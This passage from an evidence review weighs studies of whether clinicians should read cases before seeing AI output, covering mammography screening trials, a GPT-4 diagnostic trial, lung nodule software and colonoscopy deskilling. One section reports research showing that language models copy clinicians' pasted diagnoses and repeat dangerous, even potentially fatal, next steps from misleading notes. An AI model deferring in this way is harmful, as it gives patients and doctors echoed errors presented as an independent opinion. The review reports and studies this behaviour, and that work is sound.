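Judging before seeing the AI's advice did little to protect breast radiologists from wrong advice in a more recent experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a heat map of the areas it was based on. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one risk category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists saw some of the advice before making their decision and some after.

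When radiologists saw the wrong AI advice before judging, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they judged first, they changed their answer to match the advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a range for the true difference from 8 percentage points in favour of seeing the AI first to 12 in favour of judging first.

The two rates measure slightly different things. The first includes radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the AI, so it probably overstates the harm of seeing the advice early. The second counts only radiologists who abandoned a correct first impression.

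The heat maps made a much bigger difference than the order. With them, the rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%, although the heat-map session came last and practice may have helped. The results support heat maps more than they support the article's suggestion that a safer workflow may require an unaided first reading. The setting was also artificial, since half the cases were malignant and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept.

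Clinicians can also be more sceptical of software than of their colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each case either an AI or another radiologist as its first reader. The odds that the second reader would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI.

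Without adjusting for the quality of the first opinions, final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first. The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and the second readers did not remove them all. In an ordinary screening population, the projected recall rate was 20.8% with the AI as first reader and 16.8% with a human. Because every second reader started from an AI or human opinion, this experiment compares two sources of advice and cannot show what an unaided first judgment would add.

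### Seventy doctors and a chatbot

The most direct test with doctors who treat patients is the randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Seventy doctors joined between December 2024 and January 2025. Almost all worked in internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they had to list three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis, and propose up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each came from.

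In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the customised GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. The other 43, the clinician-first group, answered first using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and decided whether to revise.

| Condition | Whose answers | Cases | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
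| Doctors without AI | First answers of the 43 clinician-first doctors | 146 | 75% |
| Clinician-first | Final answers of the same 43 doctors | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first | Answers of the other 27 doctors | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | A sample of the AI's first responses in the AI-first group | 30 | 87% |

Both groups did better with AI than doctors did without it. The AI-first group scored three percentage points higher than the group that judged first, or just over half a point on the 19-point scale (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that AI-first is better. But judging first is unlikely to have been much better on these cases, since the interval extends less than two percentage points in its favour.

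The researchers had planned to include enough cases for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. The trial would probably have missed a smaller difference, which could still matter in a hospital that treats thousands of patients.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions most likely to affect a patient (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That is about a third of a point on the four-point scale for those decisions. The groups did almost equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

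This is the trial's strongest result for AI-first, but its analysis was weaker than the one for the total score. The main analysis accounted for each doctor answering several cases. For the actionable decisions, the researchers used a simpler test that treated cases from the same doctor as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. They also assigned doctors to the two workflows by session, with up to five doctors in each, so there were fewer than 70 independent units. The actionable score was one of several secondary outcomes, and testing several outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will reach significance by chance.

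The 75% baseline comes from the clinician-first doctors before they saw any AI output. Their gain of about seven points therefore compares the same doctors before and after seeing it, while the AI-first group's gain of about ten points compares two different groups. The baseline doctors also knew that they would see AI output later, which may have affected how carefully they worked, as in the Second Look study.

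The AI alone had a mean score of 87%, two points above the mean for the AI-first doctors. The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, which can make its lead look larger than it was. That figure is a rounded median (89.5%), and a few low scores pulled the mean below it. The doctors' scores are means, so 87% is the fair comparison. The difference between the AI alone and the assisted doctors was not statistically significant.

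Unlike the veterinary radiologists, doctors who judged first often revised their answers after consulting the AI. Their score on the actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Differences in study design may explain some of this contrast. The radiologists saw a percentage and a triangle, while the doctors got a written analysis that criticised each of their diagnoses and had to say whether they would keep or change their answers. A clinician-first rule may therefore work better when the software gives reasons that clinicians can weigh against their own.

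The two workflows differed in more than order. The system automatically showed clinician-first doctors a comparison of their reasoning with its own, although it failed to do so in about 10% of their cases. For AI-first doctors, the comparison was optional. AI-first doctors were more likely to continue the conversation beyond the required steps. Only 11% stopped there, compared with 33% of clinician-first doctors. Seeing the answer early didn't stop one AI-first doctor from noticing that the system had given a patient a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold. The system responded that it had made a mistake.

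Doctors who judged before seeing the AI output probably took longer. They spent 57 seconds more per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers removed the cases of six doctors in this group who had not always followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became significant. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

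All these results come from written cases that already contained the history, examination and test results. In practice, doctors have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. An AI-first workflow could improve or worsen those choices too, but this trial could not measure that.

### When the doctor's answer shapes the AI's

In this trial, the model tended to repeat the answers that clinician-first doctors had pasted in, so they did not get an independent second opinion. In the cases that Everett and colleagues sampled, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses almost half the time. Its recommended next steps overlapped completely with the doctor's in 52% of cases, compared with 24% when the AI went first.

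The sample covered only two of the six written cases, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely. But the finding affects how to interpret the trial, because in its clinician-first workflow the AI had read the answer the doctors committed to. The trial may therefore underestimate how well going first works with an AI that hasn't seen the doctor's view.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect on a larger scale. They tested eight AI models, some at several levels of reasoning effort (21 versions in total), on 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version analysed each case first without a clinician's notes, then with notes from an expert clinician whose list of diagnoses included the correct one, and then with notes from a clinician whose list left it out. The researchers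 wrote the clinicians' notes themselves, so no doctor made a decision based on the output.

The clinician's notes changed the models' answers even when the models were instructed to do their own analysis. The share of runs in which a model's list matched at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. When Lopez and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, using data from the 70-doctor trial, the share rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

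Good notes helped every version: the correct diagnosis appeared on the AI's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average, although the model may have copied it from the expert. Misleading notes made it appear 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions.

Individual models varied widely around this average. Misleading notes lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points but had no measurable effect on Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, at its highest reasoning setting. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell by 10.4 points with no extra reasoning and by between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it. A hospital that tested a clinician-first workflow with one model could therefore get quite different results after switching to another.

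The models also repeated dangerous advice from the misleading notes, which included next steps that clinicians had rated for potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could cause death, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11.1%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also restored accuracy in the three models where the researchers tried it.

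These results don't show that doctors should see the AI's analysis before giving their own. A chatbot could analyze the case first but reveal its analysis only after the doctor has answered, so that each judges the case independently. The 70-doctor trial did not test this arrangement.

### Marks on lung scans

There is little direct evidence on the reading order that Germany requires in lung screening. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of commercial AI in lung screening, and only one tested both second-reader and concurrent use. The reviewers rated all 11 as having a high risk of bias.

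In that study, by Hsu and colleagues in Taiwan, three trainees and three experienced chest radiologists looked for nodules, the small round spots that can be early lung cancers. Sensitivity was 80% when they read first and 79% when the marks were there from the start. Specificity was 82% and 81%, respectively. The review counted only the 57 screening scans, so with six readers, a one-point difference in specificity amounts to three or four readings at most.

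The design could also have hidden a real difference. Everyone read the scans alone and then with the software, and eight weeks later read them using the software concurrently. Because concurrent reading always came last, practice or memory could have improved its results. The study also counted nodules of any size, including many too small to need follow-up in a screening programme. It gives no reason to prefer either order on accuracy, but it is too small to show that they are equally accurate.

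Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, combined results from seven studies published between 2010 and 2022, some of which used older detection software. In the three studies of concurrent use, sensitivity rose from between 64% and 72% without software to between 80% and 84% with it. In the five second-reader studies, it rose from between 21% and just under 74% to between 38% and 86%. (The Taiwanese study is in both groups.) The starting points differ so much that a comparison of the final figures would mostly reflect differences in scan difficulty or reader skill.

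The stronger argument for concurrent use is about reading time. Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, suggest that hospitals may have been slow to adopt second-reader software because radiologists have to go through each scan twice. With concurrent use, radiologists check the software's marks and then search the scan once for anything it missed.

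Estimates of the effect on reading time are very imprecise. Singh and colleagues found that second-reader software added about 78 seconds per scan compared with unaided reading, but the confidence interval runs from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. Concurrent use saved 11 seconds, with an interval of roughly eight minutes in either direction because only two studies contributed. Geppert and colleagues describe larger savings in individual experiments, including one in which the median reading time fell from 160 to 86 seconds with concurrent software.

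If reading first does add 78 seconds per scan, it would add about a quarter to the five-minute reading time that the German environment ministry assumed, and 78 minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 60 scans. These studies don't support the ministry's expectation of almost no extra time, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

Concurrent marks can save time in real screening even when people make them. Nair and colleagues had radiographers mark nodules on scans from a British screening trial before four radiologists read them. With the marks, the radiologists' average reading time fell from the 9.1 minutes they took alone to 7.2 minutes. Their sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, but their false alarms also rose, from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. No group read the scans first and then saw the radiographers' marks, so the order might explain some, all or none of the improvement.

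### Advice to read first without a comparison

Some researchers who recommend that clinicians judge before seeing AI output have not tested another order. In *AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can’t Replace Your Doctor*, an essay for *Time*, Doraiswamy and Benioff (2025) describe a Duke University study that one of them worked on. The team tested FDA-cleared software that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds on brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The software helped expert radiologists find these subtle signs, but it also raised false alarms, often by mistaking harmless blurs for something dangerous. The team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully first and use the software as a second opinion, "not the other way around".

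The essay describes no group that saw the software's output first. The Duke team appears to have inferred its recommendation from the false alarms. False alarms are a reason to check the software's marks, which radiologists can do in either order. They support reading the scan first only if seeing the marks early makes radiologists worse at rejecting false ones, and if that harm outweighs the benefit of any real bleeds the marks help them find. The Duke team may be right, but the results described in the essay can't confirm it.

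*Assessing the impact of automated assistive automated detection and severity grading software* (Liseune, Magalhães and colleagues, 2025), a company study of similar software, had the same gap. In it, 16 radiologists read 199 brain scans with and without the company's product.

In other studies, all the clinicians judge before they see the AI output. In the first of two experiments in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately* (2025), radiologists assessed 75 prostate MRI cases alone, saw the AI's predictions and then made a final decision. Nobody saw the predictions from the start, so the experiment doesn't compare the two orders. Mock-juror experiments, such as the one with 282 participants that AJMC (2026) describes, deal with legal responsibility for a missed diagnosis and don't measure diagnostic accuracy.

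### How far ahead the AI can be

The AI in the 70-doctor trial scored 12 points higher than doctors without AI, but the gap can now be much larger. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide what to ask or test next. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

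The physicians were generalists, which exaggerates the gap on the hardest cases. In *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 박 (2026) reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams usually handle such cases in hospitals. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that they did not show what would happen to patients.

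These results don't test order, because the system and the physicians worked separately and no physician saw its answer. But they do affect how much accuracy a clinician-first rule could sacrifice. If errors on the hardest cases were independent, cases where only the AI was right would be almost nine times as common as cases where only the physician was right. By the break-even condition, for going first to do better, seeing the AI's answer early would have to increase acceptance of wrong answers almost nine times as much as acceptance of right ones. Physicians who went first would lose most of what such a system could add if they kept their answers as firmly as the veterinary radiologists did, but much less if they revised as readily as the doctors in the GPT-4 trial. Microsoft has announced a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers could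 record physicians' judgments before and after they see the system's answer.

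## What happened when AI was used in routine care?

Each experiment on reading order involved at most 70 clinicians, who worked through cases that researchers had chosen. Screening programmes have used detection software on hundreds of thousands of women. Their results show what happens under normal workloads, but hardly any programmes compared one reading order with another.

### Early mammography software in practice

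In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a large study of an early kind of cancer detection software in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using records from 43 mammography sites in three American states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the sites started using the software during that period, when the software's labelling told radiologists to read the films first. At those seven sites, the cancer detection rate barely changed (4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before, 4.20 after). Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that difference could be due to chance.

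These radiologists were new to the software and worked from film. Constance Lehman and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015 that practice and digital images had not improved the results. They compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, and specificity was almost the same. For the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was about 83% with the software and 90% without it.

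The British trial CADET II, which Fiona Gilbert and colleagues published in 2008, had a more encouraging result because it tested whether one reader with software could match two readers without it. In the main part of the trial, about 28,000 women had their mammograms read both ways. Two readers found 199 of the 227 cancers, and one reader with software found 198, but the single reader recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). The trial did not include single readers without software, so it can't show how much of the single reader's performance was due to the software.

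### How reading first could disappoint

Radiologists who followed the early labels could only add suspicions to their first reading, so compared with that reading, sensitivity couldn't fall and specificity couldn't rise. The results from Fenton's seven sites fit this pattern, with many more false alarms and few if any extra cancers detected.

The extra cancers were probably few because useful marks were rare. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and that radiologists overlook visible signs in a tenth of them, roughly the FDA's estimate from 1998. That is one overlooked cancer in every 2,000 mammograms. If the software puts two false marks on each mammogram, the radiologist has to dismiss 4,000 false marks for each overlooked cancer. After dismissing that many, the radiologist may well dismiss the correct one too.

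Lehman's comparison of the same radiologists with and without the software is harder to reconcile with the label, because their sensitivity was lower with it. They may have searched less carefully in the first reading because they expected marks to follow. They may also have looked at the marks early, or dropped a concern when the software left that area unmarked, both of which the labels warned against. Or the two sets of women may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

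The data can't settle this because both American studies recorded whether a radiologist had the software, but not when the radiologist opened the marks. Nobody knows how many followed the label. Neither study had a group that was meant to see the marks from the start. Their results are evidence against that generation of software as American radiologists used it, in whatever order they looked at the images and the marks.

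### Sweden: risk scores before the reading, marks after it

Studies of newer software have a similar limitation. Most compare standard double reading with a new pathway that changes the number of readers, what they see and when they see it. If the new pathway does better, the timing may or may not be the reason. These studies can still help answer whether requiring a clinician to fully read every case first would prevent the use of something that works better.

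MASAI, the Swedish trial that used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, is the strongest study because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose which. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all 105,934 women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms were almost equal (772 and 765), and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

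The trial's main purpose was to measure interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. In the latest MASAI publication, Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that the AI pathway is unlikely to miss many more cancers than double reading. Lund University's own announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", which the trial doesn't show.

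The two results also differ in size. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards (82 and 93). Double reading might have caught the other 65 at a later round, when they could have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade (100 against 67). All the extra cancers found at screening raise the AI group's sensitivity, including any that would never have caused harm.

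The MASAI researchers deliberately showed radiologists the software's risk score before they read each mammogram, aiming for what Hernström and colleagues call "a beneficial bias". Radiologists would be less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk mammograms if they knew cancer was rare among them, and less likely to miss cancer on high-risk ones if they knew it was common there. Clinician-first rules try to prevent this kind of influence. The pathway did well overall, but we can't tell whether the influence helped, because no group used the same pathway with the scores hidden.

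Radiologists also relied a good deal on their own judgement. Their instructions favoured recalling the women with the very highest scores, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

A clinician-first rule that covered only the marks on the image would have allowed MASAI's procedure, since radiologists turned the marks on at the end of each reading, but a rule that covered all AI output would have required hiding the score. Hiding it need not lose much of the saving in readings, because software can assign a second reader without showing the first one the score. But if seeing the score early helped radiologists find the extra cancers, hiding it might mean missing some of them.

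### Germany: a tag before the reading, an alert after it

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, used both AI-first and clinician-first steps. The AI's "normal" tag appeared in the worklist before radiologists judged, and its "safety net" alert came after a radiologist's all-clear. The study compared women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer with women for whom neither did. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They also recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3).

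The alert seems to explain much of the difference. The alerts that radiologists accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of those recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% of recalls in the study as a whole. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, while the adjusted gain was 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, which may be a little too strong, since the second radiologist might have caught some.

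This is the best evidence from routine care that a clinician-first workflow can work. The AI interrupted radiologists for fewer than 1 in 100 mammograms, so they had far fewer false marks to dismiss than with the early software. But the study had no comparison group of radiologists who saw the same marks from the start, so it can't show that delaying the marks was better. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody will know how many of those women had cancer until follow-up is complete. If many did, radiologists stuck too firmly to their first judgments.

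The effect of the "normal" tag is less clear. The software classed 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal, and radiologists still found 20 cancers among them, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms that the software would have classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000. The lower rate in the AI group is consistent with the tag making radiologists search less carefully. But the numbers are small and unadjusted, and radiologists recalled women with these mammograms slightly more often in the AI group (12 per 1,000) than in the control group (11 per 1,000), which is evidence against that explanation. Even if the tag did lead radiologists to miss cancers, the difference in rates would amount to about 16 missed cancers in the AI group, far fewer than the 204 found after an alert.

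Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. Sossavi and colleagues describe this difference as a 43% fall in reading time, but it doesn't show how much time the tag saved. Normal mammograms are usually quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group.

PRAIM's largest weakness is that radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the tagged mammograms, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer could not at first zoom all four images together. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis plan, giving most weight to mammograms that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, based on the radiologists involved and the software's classification. The adjustment matters a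 great deal, because in the raw figures the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000) and only slightly more cancers found (6.4 versus 6.0 per 1,000).

In situ cancers also account for more than half of the adjusted gain. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### Software in place of the second reader

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) avoided comparing different groups of women in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, the main report on ScreenTrustCAD. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and the software independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Any of the three could refer a mammogram for discussion, where two radiologists saw the AI output and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination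 of readers would have found in the same women.

| Who reads first | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers found by 4%, reduced recalls by 4%, and halved the number of first readings by radiologists. It also increased the number of mammograms sent to discussion by 21%. The remaining radiologist read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output, so these gains are compatible with a rule that clinicians judge first.

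The discussions differed from what would happen in practice. When only the software had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists in the discussion knew that two colleagues had already cleared it. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them less likely to recall the woman, so the study may underestimate the software. Because all the women went through the same process, the study can't show whether one combination would lead to more interval cancers than another.

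In the GEMINI study of 10,889 women in Scotland, the regular readers did not see the AI output. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers rechecked 1,345 mammograms that the software had flagged and the regular readers had cleared. They usually needed less than 30 seconds for each, and they recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Standard reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check added about 10%. Readers had already discussed and cleared four of the 11 women.

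The extra check increased recalls by 11% and the number of readings by 6%. The researchers simulated a way to offset this, in which the software served as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman didn't need to come back. With both changes, radiologists would find 10% more cancers with about the same number of recalls, and would do between 19% and 31% fewer readings, depending on how many people reviewed each alert. A person would still read every mammogram before seeing any AI output. The reduction in readings is less certain than the 11 cancers because it comes from a simulation, and first readers may read differently if they know that a colleague might not read the mammogram after them.

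### When nobody reads the low-risk mammograms

A rule that a clinician must read every case prevents software from clearing some mammograms alone. A Spanish trial published in 2026, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, tested that arrangement on 31,301 women. Each woman's mammogram went through standard double reading and, in parallel, through a pathway in which the software cleared the low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, this pathway reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, compared with 44% in MASAI. The trade publication AuntMinnie reported that it also found more cancers (*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

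The extra cancers must have been found in the part of the pathway where radiologists had AI support, since leaving mammograms unread can't detect more cancers. A programme could offer that support and still have someone read every case. Here, a rule requiring every case to be read would mainly take up more of radiologists' time.

PRAIM gives an idea of how much time radiologists spend reading mammograms that AI has tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read them. The programme would have found nearly as many cancers, with 15% fewer recalls than the control group and 57% fewer readings. In the AI group, it would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among tagged mammograms but avoided 1,885 false alarms. At 39 seconds each, one reader needs almost 1,700 hours to read the tagged mammograms, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers,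 and two readers need twice that.

Reading by AI alone in ScreenTrustCAD is a more extreme version, since a radiologist would see only the mammograms that the software flagged. It would have meant 768 fewer recalls and only four fewer cancers found. The software missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist flagged and found 19 that both radiologists missed, so switching to AI alone would also change which women had their cancers found.

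In these studies, requiring a full human reading of every mammogram takes a lot of staff time and causes many false alarms, but it also lets radiologists find a few cancers that the software misses. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends partly on what radiologists would otherwise do with the time. A programme with too few radiologists might have to screen women less often to meet it.

### Comparing the arrangements across studies

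The 2026 meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. On average, adding AI changed neither the number of cancers found (1% more, 95% confidence interval 4% fewer to 7% more) nor the number of recalls, but results differed depending on how AI was used.

| Arrangement | Cancers found, compared with usual reading | Recalls | Human readings |
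|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by AI | 2% more (2% fewer to 7% more) | 11% fewer (4% to 18% fewer) | 44% to 70% fewer in most studies |
| AI replaces one reader | 2% fewer (8% fewer to 5% more) | 12% more (10% fewer to 39% more) | About half as many first readings, but often many more disagreements to settle |
| Concurrent workflow | 31% more (10% fewer to 91% more) | 3% fewer (28% fewer to 31% more) | No change |

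In these figures, triage appears to save the most work. Cancer detection changed little under triage partly because researchers usually set the threshold so that the programme would find as many cancers as before. The apparent advantage of concurrent use comes from two before-and-after studies, and its confidence interval is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

When AI replaces a reader, clinicians can end up reading less but settling more disagreements. In two large simulations, roughly four times as many cases needed another opinion. Sossavi and colleagues report that discussions to settle disagreements fell by 21% in ScreenTrustCAD, but they rose by 21% according to the trial's own figures above.

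The meta-analysis has no category for a clinician-first alert like the one in PRAIM, so it doesn't show how that workflow compares with the others. Its search for studies ended in January 2024, before PRAIM and the final MASAI results. Most of the 13 studies were simulations that applied software to old mammograms. If the software flagged a woman whom radiologists had cleared at the time, nobody investigated, so the simulation may count a real cancer as a false alarm. The radiologists had also read those mammograms without AI, so the simulations can't include automation bias or any other change in how radiologists read when they use AI.

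Newer studies with single readers also found more cancers with AI. In a Korean study described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the detection rate was 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. The review also averages the results of this study, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, but advises against using the average because the three studies addressed different questions.

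*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest American study, which used AI both before and after the radiologist's first decision. Radiologists at 109 sites had the software's marks and a four-level rating for the first reading. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the software considered suspicious, a breast imaging specialist could review the case and send it back to them. This happened for 8% of examinations. The sites found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations with this workflow, compared with 4.6 in the months before it, and recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%.

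The study can't show whether the marks at the first reading or the later review caused the difference. It also compares two periods, so other changes at the sites may have contributed. Seven of its nine authors worked for the company that makes the software.

Most of these studies also lack long-term results. Six of the 13 in the meta-analysis had no data on interval cancers, and the PRAIM and GEMINI researchers are still collecting theirs. MASAI has two years of follow-up, which is enough to count interval cancers but not to show whether fewer women die of breast cancer. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. This will make it harder to find women screened without AI for comparison.

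## Does going first protect clinicians' skills and patients' trust?

An order rule might be worth having even if it didn't make current diagnoses more accurate. Clinicians who judge each case before seeing the AI's output may keep the ability to work without it, and patients may trust them more. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared that relying too much on AI would lead to a loss of skills. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study.

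### Fewer adenomas in Poland

That study was about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-marking software in late 2021. The clinics used the software only on some days, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these colonoscopies with ones from the three months before the software arrived.

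Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived (226 of 795) and in 22.4% of the unaided colonoscopies afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the number of colonoscopies in the study also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tiredness or lack of time could explain the fall. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, though, and the extra ones partly replaced screening,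 so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

The researchers did not know how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because inspection time can strongly affect how many adenomas doctors find. She also suspects that the two groups of patients still differed after the adjustment.

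The colonoscopies with AI don't show whether doctors lost skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. The rates with and without AI could both have fallen because patients or working conditions changed, or because doctors lost skill and the software only partly made up for it.

### No lasting decline in Norway or Japan

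*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often doctors found adenomas of any size in the Polish study and polyps of at least 5 mm in the Norwegian one.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
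|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither the experienced doctors nor the others changed significantly between the first and last phases, whereas in Poland the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 30%. The Norwegian confidence intervals extend only to a fall of 24% for the experienced doctors and 21% for the others, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely there.

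Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors may also have missed more small polyps, which the study did not count. In Poland, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after the software arrived as before.

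Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, whose last phase came about 17 months after their first. Three of those seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, is closer to the Polish one because its doctors worked with and without AI during the same period. One hospital installed the software in half its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the software arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. Ordinary learning over the three years could again have affected the results, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who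 never used AI.

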